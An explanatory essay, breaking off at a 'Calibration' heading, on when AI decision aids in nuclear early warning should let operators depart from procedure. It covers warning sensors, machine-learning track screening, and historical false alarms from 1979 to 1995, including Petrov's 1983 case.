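# When should AI decision aids let operators break procedure in nuclear early warning?

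## How a missile warning is made and checked, and where AI enters

Nuclear early warning is the work of detecting a missile attack and telling national leaders about it while the missiles are still in the air. The United States and Russia each keep a network of satellites, radars, computers, and crews who watch the screens day and night. The network can fail by producing a false alarm, which is a warning of an attack that is not happening, or through a missed warning, where nobody detects a real attack or somebody dismisses the report of one. Both countries have had false alarms, and so far people have caught them.

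Militaries and their contractors are now building AI to help distinguish real launches from false alarms. Such software is a decision aid, which assesses data and advises a person who still makes the decision. That person is the operator, meaning the officer or crew who assess a warning and pass it up the chain of command, not the leaders who could order a launch. An aid will eventually be wrong, or an operator will doubt one that is right, so its designers have to decide in advance what happens then. The aid could report that it is unreliable, let the operator overrule it, help the operator argue against the alarm, or hold everyone to the written procedure. Which of these makes sense depends partly on where in the warning chain the doubt arises and how many minutes are left.

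### From launch to leadership

A ballistic missile is easiest to detect while its motor burns, when infrared satellites can pick up the heat of its exhaust plume against the background of the Earth. Most American missile warning satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each keeps the same part of the globe in view. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit for Congress, describes how the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) replaced the Defense Support Program, which began launching satellites in 1970. The changeover ended in September 2026, when the US Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

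Operators work with "tracks". According to GAO, processors on a new set of low-orbit satellites are to pick possible targets out of the raw images, join them into a track that records position, motion and brightness, and send it to the ground as a standard message.

A person or machine then has to judge whether the track is a missile. The basic method, according to a Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), is to compare its infrared signature with those already recorded from Soviet missiles. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground look much the same, so a system sensitive enough to detect every launch will also pick up many of them. The senators called balancing sensitivity against false alarms a continuing problem. It remained one in 2023, when Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential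 missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Those figures imply only about five real events a month.

Hart and Goldwater set out the likely order of events in a Soviet attack. Satellites would detect the missiles shortly after launch. Pave Paws radars on the coasts would then pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars would pick up intercontinental ones several minutes later. The intercontinental missiles would land about 30 minutes after launch. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command systems, gives comparable warning times for today of 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles.

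Every human step has to fit inside that half hour. Crews at the warning centre, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, judge whether the data are valid and whether North America is under threat. The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, take part in the assessment. The conference calls, the president's briefing and the decision follow. In June 1980, a faulty chip filled displays with phantom missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as wrong within minutes, which gives some idea of how long the crews need. They may have less than half an hour, because submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts before the intercontinental ones arrived.

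### Independent confirmation and the three conferences

Operators can check a satellite warning against radar. Satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor, while radar tracks a solid object in flight, so a natural heat source that triggers a false satellite warning will usually not appear on radar. Agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles provides independent confirmation, which the military calls dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater described it in 1980 as a long-standing and critical feature of the warning system's design, and Hays still lists it as a requirement.

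The radar check comes minutes after the satellite detection, and there are few minutes to spare. Where radar cover is thin, the check may come late or not at all. Hays notes that the United States closed its southern-facing Pave Paws radars in Texas and Georgia, which left it more exposed to missiles from the south.

Independent confirmation also protects only against errors in the sensors. The chip that failed in 1980 was in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts, downstream of every satellite and radar. Crews caught the fault because those posts also received data directly from satellites and coastal radars, and that data showed no missiles. An AI aid placed between the sensors and the crew would be in much the same position as the chip, and a crew that could see only the aid's output could not check it against direct sensor data.

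When the data look threatening or ambiguous, the American command posts hold a formal conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluate the sensor data, and the NORAD commander ends the conference by judging whether a threat to North America exists. If one may exist, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and directs early steps to help the forces survive, such as sending command aircraft into the air. A missile attack conference adds the president. Hays describes a similar sequence of scripted conferences today, with an additional one for transmitting launch orders.

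Few detections led to higher-level conferences. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 over detections that might have threatened North America. They held four threat assessment conferences, one after a real Soviet training launch and three after errors. They had never held a missile attack conference. At least in those years, duty officers and the NORAD commander did nearly all the screening, and an AI aid would be used at that level.

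### What leaders might do with a warning

The damage a false alarm can do depends on how leaders plan to respond to a warning. Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles on sensor data alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Retaliation after impact means waiting for nuclear explosions on one's own territory before launching. Waiting provides a final check that launch on warning lacks, because even if a false alarm fools every operator and general, no explosions will follow.

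The United States is deliberately vague about when it would launch. Hays lists three options, all present to some degree in American plans: launching once there is unambiguous confirmation of a large attack, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before retaliating. Britain's prime minister writes letters to the captains of its Trident submarines with instructions in case all communications fail. This arrangement is consistent with retaliating after impact.

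The Soviet record is patchier. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the procedures largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Each alarm came with a grade, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Lower command centres may have had to confirm an alarm before it reached the General Staff, though Podvig thinks the most serious alarms may have gone up automatically, with the evaluation sent later. The duty officer at the General Staff would then put the political and military leaders on a conference call. If they agreed, they would send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear detonations on Soviet soil.

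Podvig gives two main reasons for this preference. First, American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, so Soviet commanders could expect many of their missiles to survive. Second, because the Soviet Union had no forward radar sites abroad, its radars would detect an attack too late to give leaders much time. Satellites could confirm the attack independently but could not give leaders usefully more time. The arrangement still carried some risk from false alarms. The threshold for a preliminary command was not especially high, and once leaders had sent it, a reserve command post could order a launch if it established both that nuclear explosions had occurred and that the leadership was gone.

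Russia's published doctrine now allows for launch on warning. In the 2020 text, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking it or its allies. The 2024 text widens this to reliable data that aircraft or missiles have set off in a massive air and space attack. Podvig reads this as a clear sign that Russia might launch on warning data alone. He adds that such statements may serve mainly to keep an attacker guessing, and that the factors behind the old Soviet choice have not changed, which suggests to him that the basic operation hasn't either. Operators in Russia and the United States can't count on that, so they have to work as if their leaders might launch on what the warning centre reports.

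### What AI does now, and what is on order

Most of the software now in service is of an older, rule-based kind. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems that use criteria people wrote in advance to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to operators for validation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026), an overview, describes the existing systems as semi-automated and reliant on people to interpret incoming data.

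Sensor fusion, the merging of data from many sensors into one picture, is also in use. NORAD's Pathfinder tool combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which used to be held in separate systems. FORGE, a newer addition, is ground software for handling infrared satellite data. Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado accepted the latest part of FORGE for operations on 23 September 2025. The software is in use but may not count as AI, since Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, describes it as improved data processing and does not mention machine learning.

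A Northrop Grumman project aims to cut the number of false missile tracks from SBIRS with machine learning, in which software learns its categories from past examples. The algorithms examine dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and classify it as real or false while the event is still under way. Sodders reports a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks in which the method could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, gives 70% and calls the project a concept. At those rates, operators who now face 1,200 false alarms for each real event would face 240 to 360.

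The 80% matters less here than the finding that no real event was lost. That finding is reassuring only if the study contained many real events, and the Space Force announcement gives only the total number of tracks. If real events made up the same share of tracks as in daily operations, the 100,000 tracks would include about 80 of them. That would be too few to rule out a loss of one in a hundred, and all of them would be of types already recorded. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear.

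Public descriptions also leave some doubt about what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators see. In Stengel's description, the system marks a track as probably not a missile but still shows it to the operator, who decides. The difference matters a great deal for an operator's freedom to disagree, because a crew cannot dispute the removal of a track it never saw.

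The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations in early 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. In late 2026, Agahi still wrote about what Northrop Grumman had been developing in 2024 and what the technology could do if it succeeded, so it is safer to treat the project as a plan. The need for such software will probably grow. Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and GAO reports that satellites in low orbit have a harder time separating a target from background clutter. The Pentagon wants at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, though that programme is running late.

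A more ambitious plan dates from September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, invited companies to propose prototypes by the 24th of that month. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* asks for software that merges satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each output must include a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and the source of its data, which would help an operator who doubted the output.

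In the same request, DIU asks for alerts that could feed three kinds of workflow: one where an analyst takes part in each decision, one where a person supervises and can step in, and one that runs automatically. It also asks for direct links to other machines for automated command and control. The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not commit the nuclear warning centres to using the result. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, discusses the request alongside company partnerships on shooting down missiles, such as Northrop Grumman's with the AI firm Camgian.

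Other uses are still proposals. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with a library of known infrared signatures, or check sensor readings for patterns that indicate broken equipment. Mishra and Reiner expect future systems to present complex information to commanders in plain language. Hays thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave more time for more people to confer, though he also reports the worry that automated aids at this stage could raise the risk of miscalculation. Of these ideas, fault detection is the most directly relevant to false alarms, because technical failures caused several past ones. Machine learning already helps maintenance crews predict when military equipment will break down, but using it during an alarm to flag the alarm itself as a possible malfunction would be new.

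### Five departures from procedure

Written procedure specifies what operators should do with a warning at each step. Doing anything else is a departure from procedure. Five kinds of departure need separate names because their consequences differ.

An operator who thinks a warning is false can withhold it, but then superiors can't correct a mistake, and if the attack is real, they miss the warning. Passing the warning up with a dissent is milder, because superiors receive both the alarm and the operator's view that it is false, and the decision stays with them. According to Podvig, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did something close to this in September 1983, when he reported an alarm to a higher command centre as false.

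Delay means holding a report back for more checks, typically until radar can confirm or contradict the satellites. Operators may have a few minutes for this if the missile is intercontinental, and may have none if it comes from a submarine close offshore. A change in procedure can also turn a pause that once broke the rules into a required check. Until June 1980, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers, had its duty officer alert the crews on any indication of attack. By October, after the false alarms in June, it had told the officer to compare the direct sensor feeds with NORAD's data first under most conditions.

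Refusal involves orders and alerts, unlike the departures above, which involve reports. A duty officer may decline to order a precautionary alert, or a crew may decline to carry out an order. The stakes depend on what action the order would start. Bomber crews can shut down their engines after starting them, as they did twice in June 1980, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

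Skipping checks speeds up a warning and can turn a false alarm into a confirmed attack, whereas withholding, dissent, delay and refusal slow a warning down and are dangerous when the attack is real. An operator short of time might report an attack as confirmed before the radar data are in, or an officer might order an alert without comparing the feeds. A crew that sees a high-confidence alert two seconds after the data arrive could skip checks without ever deciding to break a rule.

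## What operators did in the known false alarms

Past false alarms are the best evidence of how often operators depart from procedure and what happens when they do. Historians studying the American alarms have access to declassified memos that officials wrote within days, sometimes within hours. Podvig warns that almost no documents are available for the Soviet alarms, but he is still fairly confident that historians know about the most serious incidents.

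### Two Soviet errors in the 1970s

In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction generated an order to put the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet Union's land-based nuclear missiles, on combat alert. This put duty officers in a position similar to a false alarm, although nobody had received a warning of an attack. The order went to the whole chain of command, about thirty centres from the central command post down to the missile divisions. One division-level centre obeyed and put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as an error and did not follow the standard procedure.

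Podvig takes the story from a book by Valery Yarynich on nuclear command and control, and some important details are missing, including whether the duty officers checked the order with their superiors. If they phoned and learned that nobody had sent it, they hardly departed from procedure. If each of them decided alone not to obey, the outcome is less reassuring, because they might have disobeyed a genuine alert order too. Obeying would have raised readiness without launching anything.

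In the second case, a breach of procedure caused the alarm. On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official was visiting an early-warning radar site in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling the division or the army command above it. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the site sent an alarm to every higher command centre, including the one at the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

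Podvig does not say what convinced the army's command centre or how long the alarm had been running. In a similar incident in March 1979, a Soviet computer processed an American missile trajectory meant for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to start the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

### A high-confidence warning off Oregon

The clearest American departure from procedure happened at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. The Pentagon's command centre put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a threat assessment conference call. Odom reported the call to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979). One of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

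Odom wrote that the duty officer should technically have started a more urgent "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered it, but the duty officer decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar had picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

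Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while four or five minutes remained. System confidence is the warning centre's stated judgement of whether its own report can be trusted. NORAD's confidence was justified in one sense, because the radar had worked and detected a real object, but the warning was false. The same thing had happened a few weeks earlier, when another radar reported a track with high confidence that also turned out to be a real object falling from orbit.

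Skipping the conference spared three senior people a false alarm, but if the missile had been real, they would have lost their last few minutes to discuss it. Odom thought those minutes would have been of little use, because the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision. That is a reasonable defence of the duty officer, but it would apply to almost any ambiguous warning with five minutes left.

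### Simulated missiles at NORAD, November 1979

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Staff had been testing the computers with software that simulated such an attack, and it had somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), calls that account a distortion. Nobody established exactly how this happened. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, later acknowledged that the failure could not be replicated, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether to blame a person, a computer or both.

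The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on an explanation written for Carter by Defence Secretary Harold Brown. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and that they properly began the steps for alerting others and verifying the data. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that their direct sensor data did not match. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display.

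A threat assessment conference concluded in under six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The two figures may refer to different stages of the same evaluation.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could control American forces in a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defence secretary aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown's account is probably more reliable. Although he had an interest in reassuring the president, his account was top secret and written less than two weeks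 after the event.

No operator seems to have departed from procedure that morning, but Brown conceded that mistakes were made and promised to clarify the rules for launching fighters and command aircraft. The more serious mistake came earlier, when NORAD asked for a separate computer for tests and its superiors refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

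Some AI aids would have difficulty recognizing alarms of this kind as false. Simulated attacks resemble real ones by design, so software that classifies each track by speed, motion and altitude could easily misclassify them as real. The officers caught the error because the sensors had no matching data. An aid would also need to compare the tracks with the sensor data, or at least check whether the tracks had come from a live sensor.

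### The faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. Under the standing instruction of the time, the duty controller sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines.

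The display soon cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Then the display showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from July 1980, records false readings at different command posts until 43 minutes past the hour, about 17 minutes after the first one at Strategic Air Command.

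Hart and Goldwater found that the officers had two reasons to disbelieve the displays besides the direct sensor data, which showed no missiles. The displays did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts saw very different numbers. Both clues existed only because the fault was random. If every post had received the same plausible numbers, the officers would have had to rely on the sensor data alone. An AI aid that misclassified an event and sent its result to every post would produce that kind of consistent error.

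In this alarm, procedure led to an alert step after the reason for it had gone. All the command posts were already convinced that the data were wrong when the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference came with precautionary steps, including preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and according to the National Security Archive it stayed in the air for several hours.

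Near Washington, the crew of the emergency command post had also taxied into position for take-off. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, the controller at Strategic Air Command followed standard procedures, and staff at every command centre followed their directives.

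Hart and Goldwater agreed that people had handled the false data well, and they thought starting the bombers' engines was prudent. But after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for the source. The senators questioned whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. They also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario, and asked whether controllers had enough training to balance checklists against their own judgement.

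NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. It succeeded at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and false missiles appeared again at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The sensors again showed nothing. Some bomber crews started their engines, but the emergency command post did not move, according to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD assessed the data as false within minutes.

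Investigators blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's officers had no display of the outgoing messages. GAO partly blamed software that did not adequately check those messages, which seems fair, since a single chip should not be able to turn a line test into an attack warning.

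The chip is only a probable cause of the June alarms. Engineers from Ford Aerospace concluded that it was responsible, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again in tests. A similar but smaller false alarm had occurred on 28 May, according to NORAD's talking paper.

### Brzezinski's phone call

The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA. In Gates's telling, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski waited for confirmation, and Odom called back with a figure of 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The false alarm came from exercise tapes that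 somebody had put into the computer.

The story fits November poorly. Defence officials said at the time that the alert had come "yesterday morning", an odd way to describe 3 a.m., and that it was not urgent enough to notify top officials, according to the press summary in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980 instead. The false alarm that night began shortly before 3 a.m., and the National Security Archive quotes Odom as having monitored the conference call. A figure like 2,200 also seems to fit June better, since a chip that turned zeros into 2s could well have produced it, whereas the simulation in November showed 1,400 missiles.

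The exercise tapes were involved in the November 1979 alarm, so Brzezinski or Gates may have combined two alarms into one story. June 1980 seems the more likely date for the call to Brzezinski. In both alarms, officers at the command posts had sensor data that contradicted the displays, so the story is weaker evidence of a near-launch than it first appears.

### Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

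Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the centre south of Moscow that operated the Soviet warning satellites. A siren sounded and a screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer then reported four more launches and changed its warning to "missile strike". It rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

The likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the sun, the satellite on watch and a missile field in Montana had lined up almost exactly. High clouds over the field could then have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors to resemble a missile's plume. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to keep out natural background light, but this time the angle let it in. A Soviet commission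 reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting, which is consistent with this explanation.

Whatever his instructions were, Petrov did not keep the alarm secret. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. The article also gives the popular account, in which he saved the world by breaking the rules. It says that Soviet protocol was to retaliate, that Petrov's job was to report any launches to his superiors, and that he breached his instructions by deciding not to. Petrov told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting a strike.

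In Podvig's reconstruction, Petrov had even less opportunity to withhold the alarm. The system automatically sent it to the command centre of the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov then reported that he judged the alarm to be false, and his assessment followed it up the chain of command. On this account, he disagreed with a warning that his superiors already had. In their 2000 article, Podvig and his co-authors had written that Petrov took no action, though they thought the alarm might have gone up automatically.

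Without the text of Petrov's instructions, we cannot tell whether his dissent broke any rule. The BBC says protocol required the duty officer to base the decision on the computer's readouts, which would mean Petrov departed from it. But Forden and colleagues say his centre was responsible for validating satellite warnings, in which case he was doing his job.

Petrov had several reasons for doubt besides the visual check. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a year of high tension, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he knew it produced false alarms. The strength of the alert also made him suspicious, because it had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he doubted that a real one could have done so under those conditions. A group the BBC calls "satellite radar operators" told him they had registered no missiles, though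 this may be a garbled reference to the visual check.

Ground radar could not have helped Petrov in time. Soviet radars might give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, against perhaps 30 for the satellites, so for the first quarter of an hour radar would have shown nothing whether the attack was real or not. The visual check used a picture from the same satellites that had triggered the alarm. It could expose a mistake by the computer, but a sensor fault might have affected both the picture and the alarm. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. He felt relief only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

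Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was sensible but not conclusive. Soviet planners worried about an attack on their leadership and command posts, and such an attack might not begin with a full launch. If he had relied on that argument alone, he would have been judging the warning by his theory of American strategy and not by the data.

Sources also disagree about what Petrov's report prevented. Podvig calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He thinks officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, and he sees no evidence that the General Staff was considering acting on it. If it had acted, the leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command, and they would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This is hard to reconcile with the BBC's view that a retaliatory strike was almost certain.

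The last part of Podvig's argument is the strongest, because it rests on how the Soviet Union had organised its forces. His view of what the General Staff would have concluded is less certain, because so few records are available that the lack of evidence means little. Podvig agrees that Petrov's report contributed to the correct assessment, and a preliminary command in the autumn of 1983 would have been dangerous even without a launch. The evidence supports crediting Petrov with good judgement under pressure, but not with preventing a nuclear war on his own.

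The military set up a high-level commission to investigate, which reported to the defence minister. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat so that the military would not have to admit it had rushed flawed equipment into service. He received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision, and said nothing in public for ten years.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

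On 25 January 1995 scientists in northern Norway launched a rocket to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than anything previously launched from the site, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres in view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk. The radar detected it, and by all indications the warning system generated an alarm. Norway had given notice of the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

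What happened next is unclear. That day the news agency Interfax reported that Russian missile defences had intercepted the rocket, but it withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no such defences in the region. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that during the incident he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects the president to military leaders. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

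Information about the launch seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow. But Podvig could not establish what the radar crew reported, what persuaded them or their superiors that there was no attack, or how long this took. No account describes Russian leaders sending a preliminary command. The radar made no error, so a self-diagnosing aid would have found nothing wrong. An aid that checked new tracks against notices of planned launches might have helped if somebody had entered the Norwegian notice.

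### How often operators followed procedure

| Incident | Cause | What exposed the error | Time taken | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert order, mid-1970s | Technical malfunction | Unknown | Unknown | All but one of about 30 centres departed from it |
| Soviet Far East, January 1978 | Training data | Unknown | Ended 7 minutes before "impact" | Departure caused the alarm; army command centre cancelled it |
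| Oregon, October 1979 | Falling rocket body | No second radar track | Unknown | Duty officer skipped a conference |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test software | No matching sensor data | 6 to 8 minutes | Followed |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Probably a faulty chip | Sensor data; displays that disagreed | Minutes | Followed |
| NORAD, 6 June 1980 | Same fault | Sensor data | Minutes | Followed |
| Serpukhov-15, September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Visual check; few missiles | Unclear | Disputed |
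| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Research launch | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Operators resolved three of these eight incidents by following procedure. The January 1978 alarm was probably a fourth, since the army's command centre seems to have cancelled it in the normal way. Two ended with operators doing less than the rules required. The remaining two are the 1983 alarm, where the rules themselves are in doubt, and the Norwegian rocket.

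Counting less famous alarms would raise the number that operators resolved by procedure. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute conference that ended when NORAD found a computer error in a radar system. In March 1980, test data entered the live system as real on two consecutive days. *NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) reports that staff caught both errors immediately and followed their directives. Later that month, the possible path of a real Soviet training missile appeared to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

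In November 1979 and June 1980, officers followed procedure by evaluating the data together, and they used their judgement to reject it. These cases are therefore good evidence for procedures that require people to compare sources, but they offer much less support for requiring operators to accept a decision aid's conclusions.

The table cannot show whether departing from procedure is wise in general, because every alarm in it was false and anyone who doubted the warning turned out to be right. In a real attack, the same doubts could have led operators to dismiss a true warning, so a fair comparison would also have to include such cases.

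No one can calculate how often operators depart from procedure. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody kept records of false messages from computer and communications failures, though NORAD spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Podvig reports that Soviet alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, but historians know the details of only a few.

Officials have also given misleading accounts of the alarms they did disclose. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, diplomats told NATO allies that all commands had identified the November 1979 data as false in less than six minutes. The National Security Archive notes that the same telegram attributed the fighters' launch to an earlier alert that had never happened. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm for about three decades.

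Departures from procedure may be especially hard to find, because an operator who skips a required step has little reason to write it down. The evidence for the Oregon case is a few lines in a secret memo, which became more widely known through the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Petrov's logbook is also doubtful evidence, because his superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in it.

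## The case for an aid that reports its own unreliability

The false alarms of June 1980 led the American military to change a procedure that had sent bomber crews to their aircraft on any indication of attack. Under one of the changes listed in NORAD's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, Strategic Air Command "will not posture" (raise the readiness of its forces) until it has either sufficient system confidence from NORAD or data directly from the sensors.

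The exact wording is uncertain because the scanned copy is poor. The required level of confidence appears as "M23 or BI", which is most likely "MED or HI" (medium or high). The direct data seem to have come from the warning satellites, with the Pave Paws radars as a substitute when satellite data were unavailable.

Other documents from that summer point to the same change but disagree about how far it went. On 12 and 27 June the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands not to raise their readiness or move forces on computer-generated data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. This was stricter than NORAD's version, which required only a statement of confidence. Yet Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter on 13 June that the bombers had to go on higher alert after any missile warning, however unlikely it might later prove. Brown may have been describing the old practice,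 or "posture" may have meant only steps beyond starting the engines. The full text would settle this, but it is still secret. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo of 14 June, describes a conference call to make sure every command understood the new procedures. The copy released in January 2025 is censored from the point where the memo starts to describe those procedures.

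NORAD's doubt limited the response on 6 June, before the rule existed. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's first report to Carter on the June alarms, the command posts opened a conference two minutes after the first false display. NORAD immediately assessed "no confidence" in the displays, and nobody took further alert action. But the bomber crews were already on their way to start their engines, because the order had gone out at about the minute the conference opened. Under the later rule, they would presumably have waited.

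An officer who holds back because the system has reported low confidence is following procedure, so nobody has to be as brave or as stubborn as Petrov. An AI aid that reported its own doubt could give officers the same justification for holding back, provided the procedure specified what happens next.

However, the rule would have let through the false warning off Oregon in October 1979, because system confidence was mainly a judgement about the equipment, and the radar was working.

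### What warning centres already report about themselves

Warning centres still grade their own equipment. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a security think tank, examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command. Under that instruction, which newer rules may have replaced, the command rates each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75% of the threatened area, red if it covers less than 25%, and yellow in between.

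The instruction sets stricter rules for the separate network that warns American forces overseas of shorter-range missiles. Each site's overall rating is the worst of the ratings for its sensors, processors and communications. The site must immediately report any change in status expected to last more than two minutes, with the cause and the likely time of repair. If it releases a false report, it must cancel it by data message and by voice. If a fault keeps producing errors, the site can shut off its own outgoing data.

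An aid that reported its own faults would therefore fit existing habits, but one that reported doubt about a single track would not. The instruction requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous". Hayes objects that real information is usually degraded, so designing a system on the assumption that warning will be unambiguous is "often misleading if not delusional". An aid that gives a track a 70% chance of being a missile, or declines to classify it, cannot literally meet this standard. Unless the standard were rewritten, the aid's designers would be under pressure to make it report every such track as a definite missile.

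According to the instruction itself, designers can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero. This is a good argument for reporting doubt openly.

### Calibration

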